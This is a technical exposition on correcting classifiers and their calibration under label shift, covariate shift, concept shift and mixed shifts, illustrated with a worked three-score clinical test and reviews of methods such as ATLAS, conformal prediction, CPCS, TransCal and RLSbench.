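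The learning rate, or step size, involves the same trade-off as the window. Larger steps follow changes faster but also follow more of the noise. ATLAS runs several copies of the model side by side, each with a learning rate twice that of the one before. It averages their parameters, giving more weight to copies with a lower total estimated loss so far. The number of copies grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so 10,000 rounds need nine.

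The guarantee limits dynamic regret, which is the model's total expected loss minus the total from using the best model for the true distribution in every round. Let T be the number of rounds and V the sum of all rises and falls in the class frequencies. Apart from a constant factor, ATLAS's expected regret is at most V^(1/3) · T^(2/3), or √T if the frequencies barely move. The bound on average regret per round is then about (V/T)^(1/3), which shrinks towards zero if the average movement per round does. The cube root reflects the same compromise between noise and lag as in the clinic. No algorithm can guarantee a better rate in the worst case, and ATLAS achieves this rate without needing V as an input.

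The proof assumes label shift in every round, an invertible confusion matrix, plenty of source data and a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, which holds for logistic regression but not for a deep network trained as a whole. The guarantee covers only the loss, so it doesn't ensure calibrated probabilities or accurate frequencies.

In Bai and colleagues' experiments, ATLAS did best when the class frequencies changed fast. On synthetic data whose frequencies jumped back and forth, its error rate was 4.3%, compared with 6.2% for a single learning rate and 7.9% for the original model. When the frequencies changed slowly and steadily, the single rate was slightly better (5.35% against 5.44%). An older method, which uses the average of all past frequency estimates, had a lower error rate than both, at 4.7%. On CIFAR-10 with fast random changes, ATLAS lowered the error rate from 20.8%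 to 15.0%. A variant that looks for recurring patterns in past frequencies did slightly better.

Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, went back to correcting the outputs. Each new case gives an unbiased but extremely noisy estimate of the current class frequencies, C⁻¹f(x), where f(x) is the model's probability vector for that case and each column of C is the average of these vectors for one true class. Their algorithm keeps running averages of these estimates that start at different times, and combines them according to how well they have predicted the latest estimates. It uses long averages while the frequencies are stable and short ones after a change. It then uses the combined estimate to reweight the model's probabilities in the usual way. Because the model never changes, the loss doesn't have to be convex in the model's parameters, and the method also works with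 random forests. It has the same optimal dependence on V and T.

Baby and colleagues tested all the methods with less held-out source data than Bai and colleagues had used, and the ranking changed. On CIFAR-10 with fast random changes, the error rate was 16% without adaptation, 13% with ATLAS and 10% with their own method. On MNIST, ATLAS did slightly worse than no adaptation (5.2% against 4.9%), perhaps because it retrains the model on the held-out data. Simply averaging all past estimates gave an error rate of 11% on CIFAR-10, close to the best. Correcting with the true frequencies would have lowered it to 5.4%, so noise and lag in the estimates still add substantially to the error.

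Later work has changed other parts of the procedure. *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation* (2024) also updates the network's internal features using the unlabelled stream. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) adapts EM to streaming data and models the class frequencies with a Dirichlet distribution.

Jeong, An and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift*, use a separate, calibrated classifier only to estimate the class frequencies. They show that one part of the adapted classifier's error vanishes over time and another depends on how good the calibration is, so, as with a single shift, more data can't make up for poor calibration.

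The mixture-fit test also has to run repeatedly, because the label shift assumption may hold one month and fail the next. A daily test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm about every 20 days, so a monitoring system needs a stricter threshold.

### Prediction sets after a shift

The prediction sets mentioned earlier, which should contain the true class with a probability of, say, 90%, come from a method called conformal prediction. It scores how badly each class fits a case, for instance as one minus the class's predicted probability. The method computes this score for the true class of every labelled source case and finds the threshold that about 90% of these scores don't exceed. The prediction set for a new case contains every class whose score is no higher than that threshold.

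A change in class frequencies changes how common each level of misfit is. Podkopaev and Ramdas correct for this by counting each source case w(Y_i) times, where Y_i is its class. For a candidate class y, the threshold is the smallest t that satisfies

Σ_{i: r_i ≤ t} w(Y_i) ≥ 0.9 · [Σ_i w(Y_i) + w(y)],

where r_i is the misfit of source case i. The extra w(y) stands for the new case, whose class is unknown. If no source case's misfit is high enough to satisfy the inequality, the set includes class y automatically.

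In the three-score example, the ordinary threshold is 0.75. A high score gives the set {positive, negative}, and the other two give {negative}. The sets contain the true class for 92% of source cases but 80% of target cases, because the 40% of positives without a high score make up a fifth of all patients in the target. With weights of 2.5 and 0.625, the threshold rises to 0.80. The middle group's set then also includes "positive", and coverage in the target is 95%. Coverage exceeds 90% because three scores allow only a few possible thresholds.

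*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) derives the guarantee for known weights from a general theorem that also covers covariate shift. For estimated weights, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove only that coverage reaches the chosen level as the samples used for estimation grow, provided the weighted distribution of misfits doesn't jump at exactly that level. In their test on wine-quality data, prediction sets using BBSE's weights came close to the chosen coverage but did slightly worse than sets using the true weights.

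Coverage can fall seriously short in small samples. Li and colleagues simulated 100 source and 100 target cases and found coverage clearly below 90%, even though the estimated weights were right on average, because errors in the weights don't cancel out in the coverage. One remedy is to build prediction sets that remain valid for every weight in a confidence region, so a smaller region gives smaller sets. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) had already used this approach with the older, wider intervals. Its guarantee holds with high probability for the source and target samples actually drawn, whereas the usual conformal guarantee is an average over all possible samples.

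Another option is to find a separate threshold for each class, which requires no weights. If the sets contain the true class for at least 90% of positives and at least 90% of negatives, they also contain it for at least 90% of any mixture of the two, so nothing needs to be re-estimated when the class frequencies change. But the sets are usually larger. In the example's source population, they would contain 1.84 classes on average instead of 1.16. Patients with a low score would always get both classes, so the sets would not help a doctor decide whom to send home.

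Class-specific thresholds stay valid only if the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that if inputs and classes can change together in any way, no method without target labels can always recover the right threshold for every class. An audit of these thresholds needs enough labeled examples from each class, including the rare ones. If 2% of patients are ill, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 ill patients, too few to estimate precisely the score that 90% of ill patients fall below.

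## Why covariate shift and concept shift resist this correction

In the three-score example, 32.5% of target cases score high, 30% middle and 37.5% low. If this is label shift, half of the patients have the disease, and the correct probabilities for the three scores are 0.923, 0.50 and 0.133. But covariate shift explains the same shares equally well. If the score is the whole input and p(y|x) hasn't changed, the old probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.037 are still correct, and the disease frequency is

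0.325 · 0.75 + 0.30 · 0.20 + 0.375 · 0.037 = 0.318.

Both explanations reproduce the observed shares exactly, so more unlabelled patients can't decide between 50% and 31.8%, and neither can the mixture-fit test.

Whether a change is label shift or covariate shift depends on how the data arose. Suppose the score measures a substance that the disease releases into the blood. An outbreak then produces more high scores, but the distribution of scores among sick patients stays the same, which is label shift. Now suppose the score measures exposure to asbestos dust, and the clinic starts to treat workers from a nearby shipyard. More patients score high, but the risk at each level of exposure stays the same, which is covariate shift. The data could be identical in both cases, so only someone who knows what the score measures and why the patients changed can choose the right correction.

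Assuming the wrong type of shift gives the probabilities a mean squared error of 0.040 in either direction, but the resulting decisions do different amounts of harm. At the earlier threshold of 0.1, a missed case counts nine times as much as a false alarm. If the truth is label shift, sending the low group home is worse than treating it by the equivalent of 125 false alarms per 1,000 patients. If the truth is covariate shift, treating the low group is worse than sending it home by the equivalent of 236 false alarms per 1,000 patients, because only 14 of the group's 375 patients are ill.

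If label shift and covariate shift are the only two candidates, a few labels will usually distinguish them. Among 20 random patients with a middle score, we would expect 10 to be ill under label shift and 4 under covariate shift. Someone who concludes "label shift" when at least 7 are ill, and "covariate shift" otherwise, will be wrong about 6% of the time under label shift and 9% of the time under covariate shift.

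### Counting the unknowns

With three scores and two classes, every target patient falls into one of six cells, such as "high score and ill". The shares of the six cells add up to one, so five independent numbers determine them all. Unlabelled data gives only two, the shares of high and middle scores, because the share of low scores follows from those. The other three have to come from an assumption.

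The table counts what each assumption leaves unknown, for k classes and m possible inputs.

| Type of shift | Unknown numbers | Three-score test | Numbers from unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | k − 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Covariate shift | m − 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Concept shift, with p(x) also free | (m − 1) + m(k − 1) | 5 | 2 |

Under label shift, the disease frequency is the only unknown, and there are two observations to determine it. The spare observation makes the mixture-fit test possible. Covariate shift leaves no spare observation, so no unlabelled target data can refute it. Under concept shift, the rate of illness at each of the three scores can also change, and unlabelled data contains no information about these rates.

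Covariate shift looks manageable here only because the input has three values. A record of 20 yes-or-no symptoms has 2²⁰ possible values, about a million, and an X-ray has vastly more. The unknown is then a whole function, the density ratio

v(x) = p_t(x) / p_s(x).

Label shift also changes the distribution of inputs, but there v(x) = Σ_y w(y) · p_s(y|x), so k − 1 numbers determine the ratio for every input. Under covariate shift, v(x) has no such formula. No realistic sample covers a million combinations of symptoms, so estimating v(x) requires assuming that it varies smoothly or has some other simple form.

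As an example of concept shift, suppose the patients stay the same but doctors adopt a broader definition of the disease. Half of the patients with a middle score now count as ill instead of a fifth, and the disease frequency rises from 20% to 29%. The scores have the same distribution as before, so the confusion-matrix methods and EM still return 20%, and every test based on the scores passes. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) makes the same point about a classifier's performance: if the inputs look identical in both populations, a method that uses only inputs has to estimate no change.

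Outside knowledge can narrow the range. If the doctors know that the new definition adds at most one in ten of the patients with a middle score and affects nobody else, the rate in that group is between 20% and 30%. That range comes entirely from the doctors' knowledge, and data from unlabelled patients can't narrow it further.

### How covariate shift breaks calibration

Covariate shift can harm calibration even though p(y|x) stays fixed. Calibration depends on the average risk among all inputs with the same score, and these inputs can differ in risk. If their mix changes, that average can change too.

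Suppose the 300 source patients with a middle score include 150 under the age of 60, of whom 15 are ill, and 150 older patients, of whom 45 are ill. Overall 60 of the 300 are ill, so a probability of 0.20 is calibrated. In the target, older patients make up 90% of this group. The risks are still 10% for younger patients and 30% for older ones, but the rate for the group is now

0.1 · 0.10 + 0.9 · 0.30 = 0.28.

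In general, under covariate shift,

P_t(y = j | f(x) = q) = E_s[v(x) · 1(y = j) | f(x) = q] / E_s[v(x) | f(x) = q].

This is the source rate with each case weighted by v(x). In the example, v(x) is 0.2 for younger patients with a middle score and 1.8 for older ones. The 60 ill patients then count as 15 · 0.2 + 45 · 1.8 = 84, and all 300 patients still count as 300, so the rate is again 0.28.

Under label shift, all members of a class have the same weight, so the class weights can be applied to the score alone. Under covariate shift, patients with the same score can have different weights, which can't be determined from the score, so canonical calibration is not enough, though it is sufficient for label shift. A classifier that returned the true p(y|x) would stay calibrated under covariate shift, because all inputs with the same output would have the same risk.

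The example also assumes that the clinic records age. If it doesn't, the rate for a middle score rises from 0.20 to 0.28, and nothing in the data explains the change. For anyone who sees only the scores, this is concept shift. Whether p(y|x) stays fixed therefore depends on what x includes, and leaving out a single risk factor can turn a correctable shift into one that requires labels to correct.

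### Calibrating with density ratios

In 2020, several groups tried to estimate v(x) and use it for calibration. Pampari and Ermon, in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, showed that ordinary temperature scaling can leave a network miscalibrated on new data even if the network was adapted to that data during training. They proposed weighting the source cases instead. Park, Bastani and colleagues developed a similar method, CPCS, in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*.

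CPCS starts by training a second classifier, the discriminator, to tell source inputs from target inputs. If both samples are equally large and g(x) is the probability that x came from the source, then

v(x) = (1 − g(x)) / g(x).

It then chooses the temperature that minimizes the squared error on labelled source cases, with each case weighted by v(x). This requires every kind of input in the target to also occur in the source, and not too rarely.

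Small errors in g(x) matter most for the cases with the largest weights. An input with g(x) = 0.02 has a weight of 49, and one with 0.01 has a weight of 99, so an error of one percentage point can roughly double a case's weight. Park and colleagues prove a bound on the calibration error that multiplies the discriminator's excess error by (1 + U)⁴, where U is the largest possible weight, so the factor is 10,000 when U = 9.

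CPCS also learns new features that make source and target inputs hard to tell apart, to keep the weights small. The table shows the calibration error on the target, in percent, averaged over ten runs. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers. In the last row, the source is camera photographs of office objects and the target is Amazon's product pictures.

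| Source → target | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | With weights | With weights and new features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 42.4 | 36.9 | 7.7 | 10.6 |
| MNIST → USPS | 21.3 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 33.9 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 21.6 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 60.0 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 8.6 |
| Camera → Amazon | 35.1 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 21.3 |

Weighting worked very well from USPS to MNIST, but from MNIST to SVHN its error was more than twice that of plain temperature scaling. Handwritten digits rarely look like photographed house numbers, so nearly all the source images had weights close to zero and the calibration depended on the few that remained. Those weights also varied greatly from run to run. A perfect discriminator would separate the two datasets, leaving no usable density ratio.

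The new features helped in most cases, but they can also introduce errors. In the age example, features that discard age would make the middle-scoring patients in both clinics look alike. The discriminator would find no difference, all the weights would be 1, and the method would estimate a rate of 0.20 when the true rate is 0.28. Training also rewards features that predict the class in the source, which makes discarding age less likely but doesn't rule it out.

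*Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020) introduces TransCal, which tries to make the weights less extreme by raising each one to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, a weight of 99 becomes about 10. The true weights average 1 over the source, so if the weights in a sample average more than that, TransCal adjusts the estimated calibration error for the difference, which reduces the estimate's noise.

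On Office-Home, a collection of pictures in 65 categories and four styles, the calibration error averaged 26.8% without calibration, 16.8% with temperature scaling, 19.8% with CPCS and 13.5% with TransCal. Temperature scaling on labelled target data achieved 6.2%. CPCS did worse than ordinary temperature scaling, which ignores the shift, and TransCal removed less than a third of the gap between ordinary temperature scaling and having labels. TransCal also chooses λ and the temperature together to minimize the estimated error. This is questionable, because it favors weights that make the classifier look calibrated over accurate ones.

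Researchers are still working on the density ratio. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) addresses ratios with no upper limit, which the bound for CPCS excludes. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that standard weighting can be unstable in finite samples. Both papers address prediction rather than calibration.

### What the wrong assumption costs

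Moreo tested the same kinds of methods under label shift and covariate shift, and his results show what goes wrong when the two are confused. For covariate shift, he fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa to recognize positive reviews from one website and applied them to reviews from another, using IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp. For each pair of sites, he drew 100 samples of 250 reviews, which shifted gradually from all source reviews to all target reviews.

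None of the four existing methods for calibration under shift did better overall than Platt scaling on the source data, which ignores the shift. Three of them (CPCS, TransCal and Head2Tail) beat it when the classifier was trained on Yelp business reviews and applied to film reviews, while LasCal, which assumes label shift, tended to do poorly there. This was probably the largest change in the experiment, so it may have been the only case where the benefit of weighting exceeded the noise it added.

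EM, one of the best methods under label shift, did poorly. Running TransCal first made EM far worse, with some enormous errors, probably because the two methods together correct for the same change twice.

Under covariate shift, the methods for estimating class frequencies ranked in almost the reverse of their order under label shift. Counting the predictions tended to beat EM, KDEy and the soft confusion-matrix method, and averaging the uncorrected probabilities was better still. Averaging the probabilities from TransCal worked best, but it ranked last of 13 methods under label shift. On the spam dataset, with logistic regression, its estimates were off by an average of 16 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for EM.

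The covariate-shift result needs caution because all three review datasets contain equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The true frequency was therefore close to 50% in every sample, and always estimating 50% would have given an average error of only about 2.5 percentage points. TransCal's temperature can pull probabilities towards 0.5, which would help here but hurt under label shift, where the true frequencies ranged from 0 to 100%. The experiment clearly shows that label-shift methods can infer a change in class frequencies when there is none, but it is weaker evidence that TransCal could track a real change caused by covariate shift.

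Moreo concludes that people need to be fairly sure which shift they face before choosing a method. One method, which infers a classifier's accuracy from the drop in its confidence, ranked fairly high for estimating frequencies under both shifts, but under label shift it was still clearly worse than the methods designed for label shift.

### When class frequencies aren't the only thing that changes

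Real populations rarely change in just one way. During the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of positive tests changed at the same time as treatments, patients' ages and the virus itself. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, use this example to motivate what they call relaxed label shift. The class frequencies may change freely, while the inputs within each class may change a little:

max_y D(p_s(x|y), p_t(x|y)) ≤ ε,

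where D is some measure of distance between distributions and ε is small.

A small ε doesn't guarantee a small error in the estimated frequencies. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. A classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates can then each change by at most ε, and the hard confusion-matrix estimate can be wrong by up to

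ε / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

For the three-score test, the denominator is 0.55. If a new scanner lowers the true-positive rate from 0.60 to 0.50 while half of the patients are ill, the test flags 27.5% of them and the estimate is 0.41 instead of 0.50. For the weak test, with rates of 0.30 and 0.25, a two-point drop in the true-positive rate would lower the estimate by 20 points.

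RLSbench measures what happens in practice when both the inputs and the class frequencies change. It combines 14 datasets of images, text and tables whose source and target inputs differ in, for example, hospital, year or style of picture. Garg and colleagues resampled the targets to change the class frequencies as well, which gave 560 source-target pairs. They trained more than 30,000 models on these pairs using 13 domain adaptation methods, which use unlabelled target inputs to adapt the network itself.

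The methods often beat a network trained only on the source when the class frequencies hardly changed, but all the popular ones except Noisy Student tended to do worse than that network when the frequencies changed a lot. Methods that make source and target features look alike have this problem because they push the network to predict each class equally often in both. Suppose cats make up 50% of the source images and 90% of the target images. If the features match perfectly, a network that is accurate on the source predicts "cat" for half of the target images, so it mislabels at least 40% of them.

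Garg and colleagues repaired much of the damage with two simple steps. In each pass through the training data, they sampled equal numbers from every class, using the network's predictions as labels for the target data. After training, they estimated the target class frequencies with RLLS, EM or a plain average of the predictions, and reweighted the network's outputs as under ordinary label shift. This often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when the frequencies had changed a lot, and otherwise changed it by less than half a point.

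No method was best everywhere. FixMatch, which trains on its own confident predictions, did best for images. For text, the best choice was the network trained only on the source, followed by reweighting. Three methods designed for this combination of shifts often failed to beat the source-only network. Reweighting slightly harmed some methods when the class frequencies had barely changed.

These results are encouraging for label-shift estimators, which had no theoretical guarantee in this setting. But the benchmark measures accuracy and the error in the estimated class frequencies, not calibration, and a correction can improve accuracy without making the probabilities right. Garg and colleagues also found that the quality of the frequency estimates depended on how the inputs within each class had changed, but left the mathematical explanation to future work.

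It is also hard to tell whether ε is small for a given dataset. RLSbench treats a newly collected version of CIFAR-10 as one of its milder shifts. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) judges by eye that the differences between CIFAR-10 and another such version, CIFAR-10.1, may be too large for the assumption. It therefore alters test images to control the size of the change.

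### Weaker assumptions and what they need

Sometimes a more specific assumption makes a mixed shift correctable. The simplest case is a change in the mix of subgroups within a class. Suppose half of the ill source patients have a severe form of the disease, and 90% of them score high, 10% middle and 0% low. The other half have a mild form, and 30% of them score high, 50% middle and 20% low. Averaging the two groups gives the earlier rates of 60%, 30% and 10% for ill patients. If half of the target patients are ill, all with the mild form, then 17.5% of target patients score high, and the hard confusion-matrix method estimates a disease frequency of 0.23 instead of 0.50.

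If the source labels record the form of the disease, treating "severe", "mild" and "healthy" as three classes solves the problem. Label shift then holds for all three, and solving the equations for the three scores gives exactly 0, 0.50 and 0.50. The equations have a unique solution only if the classifier distinguishes the subgroups well enough. In this example, three scores are just enough for three classes, which leaves no spare observation for the mixture-fit test. The method can't help with subgroups that never occurred in the source.

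Generalized label shift allows p(x|y) to change as long as some representation of the inputs keeps its distribution within each class. For example, a new scanner might make every image brighter, and standardizing the brightness may restore label shift. The usual correction then applies to a classifier trained on the standardized images. Finding such a representation without target labels is difficult. Features that look alike in both populations aren't sufficient, as the example with cats showed. IW-DANN and IW-CDANN, two of the three specialized methods that did poorly in RLSbench, were designed for this assumption.

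*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* introduces sparse joint shift, in which the class frequencies and a few features can change together. The remaining features must keep the same distribution among cases that share the class and the values of the changed features. In the earlier example of brain scans from an older population, age and tumour type could both change, as long as a given type of tumour at a given age still looks the same.

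If age is the only changed feature and the clinic records it, label shift holds separately within each age group. The clinic can then estimate the disease frequency in each group and correct its probabilities with that group's weights. Suppose the frequency stays at 10% among younger patients but rises from 30% to 60% among older ones. The clinic should then multiply the older patients' odds by 3.5 and leave the younger patients' odds unchanged. This method requires enough labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases in every group.

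Correction is much harder if nobody knows which features changed. If at most two of 20 features have changed, there are 211 possibilities to compare, and several may fit about equally well. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) also reports inconsistencies in the algorithms originally proposed for this search, which could keep them from finding the best solution, and suggests improvements.

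In open-set label shift, a new class appears in the target data while the known classes keep their input distributions. Ordinary estimators have to divide the new cases among the known classes. The mixture-fit test can detect a new disease, but not one that produces the same score distribution as some mixture of the known classes.

Even with only one known class, unlabelled data may give only a limit on the share of a new class. Suppose the source contains only healthy people, of whom 5% score high, 30% middle and 65% low, and the target has the usual shares of 32.5%, 30% and 37.5%. If a share h of the target is healthy, healthy people with low scores make up 0.65h of the target. This can't exceed 0.375, the share of all patients who score low, so h is at most 0.375/0.65, or about 58%, and at least 42% of the patients must belong to a new class. The true share of the new class is 50%, which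 is above this minimum because a tenth of the ill patients also score low. To get the exact share from the scores, we would need to know of a score that healthy people sometimes receive and patients with the new disease never do.
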